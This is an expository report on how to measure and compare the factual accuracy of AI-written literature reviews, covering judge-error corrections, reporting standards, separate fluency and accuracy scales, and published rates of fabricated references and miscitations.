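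If the judge is weak, small measurement errors can change the corrected rate a lot. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags correct and incorrect claims equally often. If J is 0.2, an error of 1 percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 5 points in the corrected rate. Even with the better judge in the example, the corrected rate would fall from 16.7% to 9.1% if the true specificity were 0.85 instead of 0.9. The formula can also give a negative rate, for example if the same judge flags only 80 of 1,000 claims. A negative rate is a sign that the judge's measured specificity may not apply to these claims, and replacing the rate with zero would hide this.

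Lee and colleagues show that the correction works on new material as long as the judge's mistakes depend only on whether a claim is right. An evaluator could then measure the judge once and reuse the figures for every system. Fiedler shows that this assumption can fail. When one model judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Reusing figures measured on one system for the other can make the worse system appear better, with high apparent confidence. In literature reviews, a judge may likewise spot one system's errors more easily than another's, so an evaluator comparing systems should label some claims from each.

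A different correction was more stable in Fiedler's simulations. In its simplest form, experts label a random sample of the claims, and the judge labels all of them:

error rate = experts' rate in the sample + (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

If the experts find errors in 18% of the sample, and the judge flags 21% of the sample and 20% of all the claims, the estimate is 17%. The full version, PPI++, gives the judge's figures less weight when they are less informative. It needs expert labels for every system, but it does not divide by J.

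### What to report with a score

Even identical texts can receive different scores. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted exactly the same claims from fewer than half of them. To make a score reproducible, a report has to state:

- which system wrote the reviews, with its version, date, settings and instructions, and how the evaluator chose the topics
- what counts as a claim, which program or person extracted the claims, and how many there were
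- which evidence the judge used, such as the full text of the cited papers or a web search on a given date
- how the evaluator labelled partial support, claims that need outside knowledge, missing citations, unresolved references and sources that nobody could open
- the exact formula, including the value of K, any severity weights and the treatment of refusals and irrelevant claims
- who or what judged the claims, with the model version and prompt for an automated judge, its sensitivity and specificity, and the number of expert labels behind them
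- how the evaluator sampled the claims and calculated the interval

The report should also state how it averages error rates across reviews. Suppose one review has 5 errors in 10 claims and another has 5 in 90. The average of the two error rates is 28%, but the rate for all 100 claims together is 10%. The figures differ because the first gives each review equal weight, while the second gives each claim equal weight.

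Publishing the raw counts for each review, ideally with the labelled claims, lets readers recalculate the score with a different K or different severity weights without repeating the audit.

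## Measuring accuracy and fluency separately

Many evaluations of machine-written reviews never count errors. Instead, readers give an overall rating or choose the better of two texts, or researchers average several scores into one. With any of these methods, a well-written review can be rated highly despite false claims.

Suppose readers rate the fluency of two reviews from 1 to 5, and experts check a sample of claims from each. To average fluency and accuracy, the evaluator subtracts 1 from the fluency rating and divides by 4, so that it runs from 0 to 1.

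| Review | Fluency (1–5) | Fluency (0–1) | Share of claims correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| B | 3.9 | 0.725 | 0.95 | 0.8375 |

Review A gets the higher combined score, although its error rate is 20% and review B's is 5%. With these figures, B scores higher only if accuracy makes up more than 60% of the total. Anyone who averages the scores is deciding how much fluency offsets a false claim. A reader who gives a single overall rating does the same, but with unknown weights.

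### Human and machine summaries on separate scales

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. They used five datasets, two of them scientific. SciNews pairs research papers with news articles for general readers, and VISTA pairs recordings of conference talks with the papers' abstracts. The other three consist of Chinese novels, news stories and EU laws.

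Crowd workers saw the source and all six summaries in random order, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and then ranked all six. To take part, applicants had to rate 20 trial samples roughly as an expert had, and 167 of the 787 did.

Averaged over the datasets, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than each model's on informativeness and faithfulness. On coherence, GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers. The pattern was similar in a subset of 24 documents from each scientific dataset. Human summaries scored higher than the average model's on faithfulness, by 0.37 points for SciNews and 0.29 for VISTA, while the models scored just over 0.1 points higher on coherence.

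Liu and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies, which asked only for an overall preference, found machine summaries as good as human ones. But in their own overall ranking, human summaries placed above each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The study shows that more fluent summaries can be less faithful, but not that fluency led the crowd workers to overlook unfaithfulness.

Faithfulness ratings also don't measure the number of errors. When four fact-checking programs could consult only the source paper, human summaries in SciNews scored 0.69 and the models' summaries scored 0.72 to 0.75. The human writers had added true background that was not in the paper, and their summaries' scores recovered once the programs could also search the web. The crowd workers had the paper too, but they still rated the human summaries as more faithful. Either they gave credit for true background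 or they did not check every claim.

### Why experts preferred OpenScholar's answers

The best-known comparison on scientific literature comes from *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that *Nature* published in revised form in February 2026. PhD students and postdocs wrote answers to 108 literature questions, taking almost an hour for each. Sixteen experts then compared these answers with those of three systems: GPT-4o without search, OpenScholar running on a small model with 8 billion parameters (8B), and OpenScholar running on GPT-4o. No one judged answers to their own questions.

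| Author of the answer | Preferred to the expert's | Tied | Organisation (1–5) | Words | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 32% | 14% | 4.63 | 281 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| OpenScholar 8B | 51% | 12% | 3.82 | 579 | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 4.47 | 716 | 38.0% | 37.1% |
| Human experts | – | – | – | 290 | 44.4% | 41.5% |

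The experts rated the organisation of the answers, and a program calculated the citation scores. Even the human answers had citation scores below 45%, partly because the program checked each sentence alone and did not count a citation in the next sentence. The citation scores are more useful for comparing the systems than as error rates.

The experts liked the GPT-4o version most, but better citations cannot be the reason, because its citation scores were lower than those of the human answers and the 8B version. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), the journal's press release, describes OpenScholar's citation accuracy as similar to that of human experts. In the preprint, that description fits the 8B version better than the GPT-4o version, which won 70% of its comparisons.

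Length is an obvious suspect. The two versions' answers were 2.0 and 2.4 times as long as the experts' in the preprint. The published paper gives averages of 706 and 1,447 words for the two versions and 424 for the experts, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026). (The article mistakes ScholarQABench, the researchers' set of test questions, for the second version of the system.)

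To test the effect of length, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten OpenScholar's answers to 50 of the questions, to an average of 333 words. Experts preferred the shortened answers or rated them a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus 12 percentage points, and the researchers do not report ties separately. Still, if experts had preferred the full-length answers mainly for their length, the share should have fallen much further.

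GPT-4o without search wrote well-organised answers about as long as the experts', but they won or tied only 46% of the time. The shortened OpenScholar answers also came from GPT-4o and were only slightly longer, so most of the difference probably comes from the papers OpenScholar found.

Those papers improved both the coverage of the answers and their citations, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The experts' comments suggest that coverage mattered more. Of 59 written explanations that the researchers analysed, 29% mentioned coverage, 23% relevance, 12% organisation and 9% citations. The experts also rated the GPT-4o version's coverage 0.9 points higher than that of the human answers, its largest lead on any scale.

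Whether accuracy played a part is unknown, because the experts did not rate factual correctness and nobody counted the false claims in either set of answers. Asai and colleagues warn that the experts may have paid more attention to the writing than to facts and citations. The experts spent an average of five minutes on each comparison, and reading a 716-word answer and a 290-word one takes about four, which leaves little time to open a cited paper.

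Between 79% and 95% of the papers GPT-4o cited without search did not exist, depending on the field, yet the experts rated 70% of its answers as useful. An overall preference for a machine-written answer therefore does not show that it contains fewer errors.

The models in this test are now old. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) explains that OpenScholar led to ScholarQA, which became the report generator in the research assistant Asta. A new comparison would need both newer models and an accuracy scale.

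### Do readers notice unsupported citations?

An earlier study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), measured accuracy and fluency in the same answers. It put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Raters first rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statements "The response is fluent and cohesive" and "The response is a helpful and informative answer to the query". They separately judged whether the cited pages supported each sentence.

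The answers read well, but their citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. One answer stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, but the NASA page it cited was about the telescope confirming an exoplanet for the first time.

The correlation between perceived usefulness and citation precision was −0.96, close to a perfect inverse relationship (−1). Individual ratings rarely correlate this strongly, so the figure almost certainly compares the averages of the four search engines. Four data points are too few to establish a general rule. Liu, Zhang and Liang suspect that some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant. If so, accurate citations do not themselves make an answer less useful.

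The versions tested in early 2023 are long out of date, and later studies instead analyse which of two answers people choose. In *Search Arena* (2025), users of AI search preferred answers with more citations, whether or not the citations supported the text. The coefficient for how strongly each citation was associated with an answer being chosen was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that users favoured longer answers, while the quality of the news sources cited had no significant effect.

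Researchers seem to be more discerning. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where they vote on answers to scientific questions, reports a clear preference for relevant citations that support the text. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of its votes. They measured the effect of each feature in standard deviations, a unit for how much answers typically differ:

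- One standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 3.5 percentage points.
- One standard deviation more variety in the sources raised it by 1.8 points.
- Length had no significant effect.

The absence of a length effect is consistent with the test of OpenScholar's shortened answers. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the citations supported the claims, so the evidence that researchers notice bad citations comes from *SciArena*'s own analysis. In a second, much smaller dataset, people with PhD-level training marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. Readers can see this mismatch without opening a paper, which is not true of most miscitations.

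Replacing the researchers with automated judges can bring back the length effect. Hou and colleagues tested four models on the same pairs, and two of them, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers.

### Accuracy and fluency can rise together

Making a review more accurate doesn't have to make it worse to read. Asai and colleagues tested three models, each answering from memory, with a simple search, and in the full OpenScholar system, which also checks and revises its draft. In the table, "quality" is the average of an automated judge's ratings for organisation, relevance and coverage. Citation F1 combines precision and recall.

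| Model | Measure | Memory | Simple search | OpenScholar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality (1–5) | 3.79 | 4.22 | 4.12 |
| | Citation F1 | 0 | 25.3 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Quality (1–5) | 3.82 | 4.24 | 4.03 |
| | Citation F1 | 0 | 41.4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | Quality (1–5) | 4.01 | 4.03 | 4.51 |
| | Citation F1 | 0.7 | 31.5 | 37.5 |

Adding a search raised the citation and quality scores of all three models, although GPT-4o's quality score barely changed. The full system improved all three models' citations further. It also raised GPT-4o's quality score but lowered those of the two Llama models. The quality score measures more than fluency, so some of the gains in it may reflect better coverage rather than better prose.

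Accuracy and fluency can also get worse together. Liu and colleagues had model judges rate the SciNews summaries and grouped the results by the length of the research paper. For the shortest third of papers, model-written summaries scored 0.03 points higher than human-written ones on coherence and 0.26 lower on faithfulness. For the longest third, they scored 0.13 lower on coherence and 0.57 lower on faithfulness.

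Since accuracy and fluency may move together, apart or independently, neither score can stand in for the other.

### Separate scales and separate raters

The cheapest way to measure accuracy and fluency separately is to give raters a defined scale for each. Fluency should cover only what a reader can judge without the sources, such as grammar, order and flow. A "usefulness" rating is a poor substitute for either because it can combine several qualities. On the usefulness scale that Asai and colleagues gave their experts, the top score required both a comprehensive overview and an answer that the reader could "fully trust".

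When the same person rates both writing and accuracy, a good impression of the writing may still raise the accuracy score. This could have happened in the Spanish-plume study, where each reviewer rated both veracity and insight. Using different people for the two ratings removes this risk. One group reads the whole review without its sources and rates only the prose. The other group receives single claims in random order, with the cited papers and just enough context to understand each claim, and labels them as right or wrong. Counting these labels gives an accuracy score that a well-written introduction cannot affect.

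This takes more people, and the second group cannot judge faults that span several paragraphs, such as a one-sided choice of papers. Someone who knows the field has to read the whole review to judge those.

### Pairs that differ in one error

An evaluator who wants to keep using overall ratings can test how much errors change them by collecting ratings for pairs of passages that are identical except for one planted error. For example, one version of a review might state that Okafor's program "detected 91% of pneumonia cases in children under five", and the other "in children over five". The two versions have the same length, style and citations, so any consistent difference in their ratings must come from the error.

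Each reader should see only one version of a passage, chosen at random, because anyone who sees both will spot the change. The evaluator needs many passages and several readers for each version, because a single error is likely to change a rating by less than the normal variation between individual ratings.

The drop in the rating is easier to interpret next to the effect of bad writing. For this, the evaluator adds two more versions with the same content in clumsier sentences. Suppose the average overall ratings are:

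| | Smooth wording | Clumsy wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claim | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Planted error | 4.4 | 3.6 |

In this invented result, clumsy wording lowers the rating by 0.8 points and a false claim lowers it by 0.1. Such ratings would measure almost only the quality of the prose. If the two figures were swapped, the ratings would be a reasonable guide to accuracy, at least for that kind of error.

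As in an audit, the planted errors should vary in kind. A second person should confirm that each error leaves the sentence as easy to read as before. Removing "may", for instance, overstates the claim but also makes the sentence easier to read.

### Reporting scores side by side

An evaluator can publish separate scores for accuracy and quality instead of combining them. DeepResearch Bench, a set of test questions for deep research systems, has one score for the quality of a report and separate scores for its citations. For example, when Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q, the quality score alone would not have shown the gains in citation recall.

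If one system writes better and another is more accurate, the two scores do not determine which is better overall, and readers have to decide which quality matters more to them. For a literature review, accuracy should clearly matter more, because an editor can fix clumsy sentences without opening the sources but has to go back to the papers to find false claims.

### Accuracy as a condition

A stricter approach requires a text to be accurate before its style counts. *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation* (Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) applies this idea to related-work sections, the part of a paper that compares it with earlier research. It divides the criteria into hard constraints, which any valid section must meet, and soft constraints, on which authors' tastes differ.

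The hard constraints are that the section cites all the papers provided and no others, that every citation is fully faithful to its source, and that the text explains how the new paper differs from earlier work. The soft constraints include the section's length, the space given to each cited paper, and whether the comparison with the new paper comes in every paragraph or at the end.

All four models that the researchers tested most closely explained how the new paper differed from earlier work, and they nearly always put the comparison where the author wanted it. Faithfulness was the hardest requirement to meet. Every citation was faithful in 20% of the first drafts by o3-mini, the best model, and in 10% of those by Llama 3.3. Feedback did not help much, and o3-mini failed more often after receiving it. An average over all the criteria would have hidden much of this weakness.

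A 20% pass rate is compatible with high accuracy per citation, because a section passes only if all its citations are faithful. The sections had to cite 13.5 papers on average. If each citation has the same independent chance of being faithful, a rate of about 89% per citation gives a pass rate of about 20% (0.89 to the power of 13.5 is about 0.2). Even at 95% accuracy per citation, a literature review with 100 citations would almost never pass.

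Mistakes by the judge make a strict condition even harder to meet. A judge that wrongly rejected only 5% of correct citations would fail about half of all perfect sections of this length. Şahinuç and colleagues tested four models as judges of faithfulness on 50 examples, some of which paired a citation sentence with the wrong paper. The best, GPT-4o, was right 82% of the time. A wrong paper is probably easier to spot than a changed number or a missing qualifier. In the main study, the system's choice of the more faithful of two drafts matched the experts' choice in 78% of cases for papers on language processing and 72% for computer vision.

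For a full review, requiring a minimum share of correct claims is therefore more practical than requiring every claim to be correct. With a threshold of 90%, review B from the start of this section qualifies with 95%, and review A, with 80%, does not, even though it is better written. If several reviews qualify, the evaluator can choose the most fluent.

The evaluator should set the threshold before seeing the results and check enough claims to apply it. If B's 95% comes from a sample of 100 claims, the Wilson interval runs from about 89% to 98%, so the true share could still be below the threshold. With 190 correct claims out of 200, the interval is about 91% to 97%, and B clearly passes. A threshold also counts all errors equally, so B could pass even if its main conclusion is among the 5% of claims that are wrong. The evaluator can prevent this by also requiring that the review contain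 no critical errors, but must then check every claim on which the conclusions depend.

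## Reading published error rates

Published error rates for references and citations written by language models run from zero to over 90%. Much of that range comes from differences between the studies rather than the models. To compare two rates, a reader has to know what each study counted as an error and out of what total, which model it tested, whether the model could search, and who or what judged the results.

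### References written from memory

The highest rate comes from an early test, *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, Descamps and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave three chatbots, all versions from July 2023, the selection criteria of 11 published reviews on shoulder disorders and asked for studies that met them. The chatbots answered from memory. Google's Bard "hallucinated" 91.4% of its references, GPT-3.5 39.6% and GPT-4 28.6%.

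Chelli and colleagues called a reference hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so a real paper with the wrong first author and year counted too. They also tried two versions of each prompt and kept the longer list. This may have raised the rates, since all the fabricated references in the cardiology test described earlier came late in their lists. Of the 471 references mentioned in the abstract, 362 came from the chatbots and 109 from the published reviews.

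Newer models still invent references when they cannot search. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, switched off search and asked three models for ten references on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes. Two experts looked up all 300 references without knowing which model had written them (inter-rater kappa 0.91). The experts found that 8% of DeepSeek-V3's references, 27% of GPT-5.3's and 50% of Grok-4's did not exist. Counting any mistake, even a wrong page number, raised the rates to 23%, 69% and 73%.

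A headline about GPT-5.3 could therefore give either 27% or 69%. Under Chelli and colleagues' definition, which lies in between, GPT-5.3 would have scored between 27% and 44%, where the higher figure also counts references with a wrong title, author, journal or year. GPT-4 scored 28.6% in 2023, so the two studies give no evidence that models have become better at recalling references, although the studies covered different topics. The rate can vary greatly by topic. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on high pressure inside the skull but nine of ten on a complication of brain haemorrhage.

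*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes a much larger test, with 69,557 citations from ten models, many of them small. A program searched three databases for each reference. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than the older Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). These rates overestimate fabrication because they include near matches. Another model searched the web for 75 near matches and 75 references with no match at all. It found that 71 of the near matches and 8 of the others were real.

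*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* gives a rate of 74.1% for prompts that asked for recent work and 55.0% for prompts that asked for foundational work. But only 42% of all citations lacked a confirmed match, so the two higher rates must have a different denominator.

Some published rates look like fabrication rates but measure something else. In *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five free chatbots for references related to 40 medical articles and reported a "complete miss" for 47.8% of them. A reference was a complete miss if none of its identifiers and links was correct and the original article did not cite it. A real and relevant paper could easily count as a complete miss. Similarly, Tang and colleagues' reference precision of 26% for GPT-5 does not mean that the other 74% of references were fabricated.

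### References found by search

Fabricated references are much rarer when a model can search. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) reports on three systems from mid-2025 that searched for papers relevant to eight research projects. The researchers checked the 641 references that human experts had not also found. ChatGPT Deep Research had invented none of its 139, GPT-4o one of 196 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 21 of 306.

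Of the 641 references, 3% were fabricated and another 64% referred to real papers but had at least one wrong detail, most often the first author. In July 2026 the researchers repeated the search for one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, and all 40 references they checked were correct in every detail. That is a clear improvement, but with 40 references the Wilson interval for the fabrication rate extends to about 9%.

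Access to search does not guarantee real references. ChatGPT-5 could search in the cardiology test and still invented some. Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented references in the three syntheses on the Spanish plume, but the tools had received all the papers in advance.

### False references in published papers

Other researchers have looked for false references in published papers and preprints whose writers may or may not have used AI. The resulting rates measure how many false references reach the literature, not how often a model invents one.

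Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched two large databases for each title, removed references to non-academic sources, repaired badly extracted titles and searched again, using Google Scholar last. Some real references always fail such a search, so the researchers counted only the failures in excess of the rate before ChatGPT.

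By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming that the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. This is a statistical estimate, not a count of references individually confirmed to be false.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found a far lower rate. Researchers at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated ones, or about 1 in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% is about 1 in 370.

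Part of the gap arises because the *Lancet* figure averages over three years in which the rate rose steeply. At the end of 2025 the audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With an average of 39 checked references per paper, this is roughly 1 in 7,600 references, which still leaves a twentyfold difference.

Coverage probably explains some of the rest. The Columbia team used each reference's identifier, such as a PubMed number, to look up the official record, then compared that record with the reference. The team did not check about 29 million of the 126 million references in the papers, and this method misses fabricated references that have no identifier. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, 54% of the fabricated references had no identifier, compared with 26% of the others.

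The two studies also set different thresholds. The Columbia team filtered out likely false alarms and called a reference fabricated only if it was missing from four databases. Of the references its system called fabricated, 91% really were, but this precision figure does not measure how many fabricated references the system missed. The *Lancet* count is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' method can catch more, but it assumes that real references are no harder to match now than before 2023. If databases are slow to list new papers, some of the excess unmatched references could be real.

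The *Lancet* audit found a rate of 16.7 per 10,000 papers for review articles and 10.6 for other types. These figures fit the audit's totals only if they count papers with at least one fabricated reference. Reviews usually have long reference lists and so more chances to include one. The comparison therefore does not show that a given reference in a review is more likely to be fabricated.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) added a manual check to an automated search for false references in 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of three language technology conferences. A program flagged references to conference papers and arXiv preprints whose titles it could not find. The researchers then looked these up, stopping at the first false reference in each paper. Of the 2025 papers, 18% had a flagged reference but only 2.6% had a confirmed false one, so the published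 rate would have been about seven times as high without the manual check.

275 papers from 2025 contained a false reference, up from 20 in 2024. Sakai and colleagues also counted a reference as false if a similar paper existed but at least two details were wrong, so some of these are faulty entries rather than fabrications. The number of flags is a useful guide when checking a reference list, since 5% of papers with a single flag had a confirmed false reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more.

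All three audits found a steep rise, and this finding is more reliable than any individual rate because each team used the same method for every year. The cause is less certain. On arXiv, fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), but the Columbia team notes that companies selling fraudulent papers may also have contributed. Authors can also copy a false reference from Google Scholar or another paper without using AI themselves. Peer review removes few non-existent references, as Zhao and colleagues found when they traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions, where 85% of the non-existent references remained.

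### Claims that their sources do not support

Miscitation rates vary just as much. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions, using a purpose-built program called SourceCheckup. The program splits each answer into statements, and a model compares every statement with every source in the answer, for a total of 58,000 pairs. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers had at least one such statement. Across all seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported.

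The 30% is a share of statements and the "nearly half" is a share of answers, both taken from the same set of answers. In a hand-checked sample in the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), answers averaged between four and five statements. If GPT-4o's answers were about as long and the unsupported statements were spread evenly, roughly four in five answers would have contained one. Only nearly half did, so the errors must cluster in certain answers, and a reader who checks one answer learns little about the next.

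The automated judge in the preprint agreed with the majority of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs. Under its generous rule, a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even one cited for something else, so two statements with swapped citations would both pass.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter rule to newer models. The researchers had 14 models write reports on general research questions, paired each sentence with its citations and opened the links. For all 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the cited pages supported only 39% of GPT-5 mini's claims, 48% of GPT-5.4's and 77% of those by Claude Opus 4.5, the best model.

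A claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the judge uncertain. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, although the model may have meant it only for the last one. GPT-5.4's failure rate of 52% therefore does not mean that 52% of its claims were false. The paper mentions 130 questions, but each model may have been tested on only 30, because the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth.

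Some of those questions came from *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), whose tests of older systems gave much better results. Cited pages supported 78% of the claims by OpenAI's deep research system and 94% of those by a Claude model with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Newer models are unlikely to be so much worse on similar questions, so most of the difference probably comes from how the two studies paired and judged the claims.

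Rates vary in other tests too. In Hirsch and colleagues' study of three open-source systems, citation recall ranged from 7% to 59%. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) reports that between 10% and 20% of claims in financial reports could not be verified from their citations. In one example, a report stated that the UK competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the date as 3 November.

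Of these tests, the one in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* is closest to a literature review. Reviewers manually checked machine-written updates to a treatment guideline. In the drafts on a rare lymphoma, a Gemini model reported 20 of 23 study results correctly (87%) and a GPT model 16 of 26 (62%). Across all the drafts, the GPT model also took the wrong data from a study 15 times and invented 12 studies. Both models exaggerated, for instance by calling modest effects "practice-changing". The samples are too small to show which model is more accurate.

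### The human error rate

Human authors also miscite papers. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations in medical articles and found that 16.9% were wrong and 8.0% seriously so. Rates varied so widely between studies that the researchers calculated a new study could find anything from 5% to 46%.

Ten years earlier, Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, had put the rate at 25.4%. The later figure is lower because the denominator changed. Many of the older studies gave only the number of references, and authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average. In 2025 the researchers estimated the missing numbers of quotations and divided by those instead. With this method, the rate for the 28 studies in the earlier analysis is 17.0%. The researchers found no improvement since the 1980s.

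The threefold difference between the human 17% and GPT-5.4's 52% is biased against the model. The human quotations had already been through peer review and editing, while the models' reports were first drafts. People judged the human quotations, and automated judges can be much stricter. When a program scored experts' own answers in the OpenScholar study, their citation recall was only 41.5%.

Other differences favour the model. The human total includes citing a review for a finding from an earlier paper, an error found in 5.3% of quotations in the studies that counted it. An automated judge would pass such a citation because the review does contain the finding. The human studies also looked mostly at reports of original research and rarely at reviews. For a fair comparison, the same readers would have to check human-written and machine-written reviews of the same topics without knowing which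 was which.

### The main results side by side

The table gives every result as an error rate, so a support rate of 77% appears as 23%.

| Study | Author of the text | Year | Task | What counts as an error | Judge | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-4 | 2023 | List studies from memory | Reference with two of three details wrong | Researchers | 29% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3 | 2026 | List references from memory | Reference to a non-existent paper | Two experts | 27% |
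| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | GPT-5 mini | 2026 | List references from memory | Reference without a confirmed match | Program | 11% |
| Hell and colleagues | ChatGPT Deep Research | 2025 | List references with search | Reference to a non-existent paper | Researchers | 0 of 139 |
| Hell and colleagues | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 2026 | List references with search | Reference to a non-existent paper | Researchers | 0 of 40 |
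| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2025 | Answer medical questions with search | Statement that no source in the answer supports | Model | About 30% |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | OpenAI deep research | 2025 | Write a report with search | Claim that the cited page does not support | Model | 22% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | Write a report with search | Claim that the cited page does not support | Model | 23% |
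| Onweller and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 2026 | Write a report with search | Claim that the cited page does not support | Model | 52% |
| Baethge and Jergas | Human authors | 1984–2022 | Write medical articles | Quotation that misrepresents its source | Mostly two raters | 17% |

The safest comparisons are between rows from the same study, such as the two models that Onweller and colleagues tested.

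### Why miscitations can remain when fabrications disappear

The clearest improvement is in references that a model finds by search, where fabrications have gone from common to rare. The search engine supplies a real title and link, so the model no longer has to remember them. There is no comparable evidence that miscitations have become rarer. To cite a paper correctly, the model still has to find the right passage and report it accurately.

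Search can turn fabricated references into miscitations. Suppose a model attaches 100 citations to its claims from memory, and 20 of the cited papers do not exist. With search, it replaces those 20 with real papers, but 12 of them are on the same topic as the claim without supporting it. The share of fabricated references falls from 20% to zero, while the number of miscitations rises by 12.

In the preprint by Wu and colleagues, only 40% to 70% of the links that models without web access provided worked. GPT-4 with search did not invent links, but around 30% of its statements lacked support.

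Models may make a smaller share of supported claims when they search more. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. As the limit rose, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude, while over 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The abstract gives the average drop as "approximately 42%", which means percentage points. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. But a model that searches more may write a longer report with more specific claims, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

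None of these studies counted miscitations in full literature reviews by the newest models. Onweller and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on general questions. ChatGPT Pro 5.5's perfect score covers only the details of its references and doesn't measure how accurately it would describe the papers.

Researchers have measured source quality even less. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that follows a claim from its citation to the supporting passage and then checks whether the source is reliable. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, whether a source is good enough for the reader's purpose depends partly on its study design, date and the population studied. A review that accurately cites a small, outdated trial would pass every test in the table.
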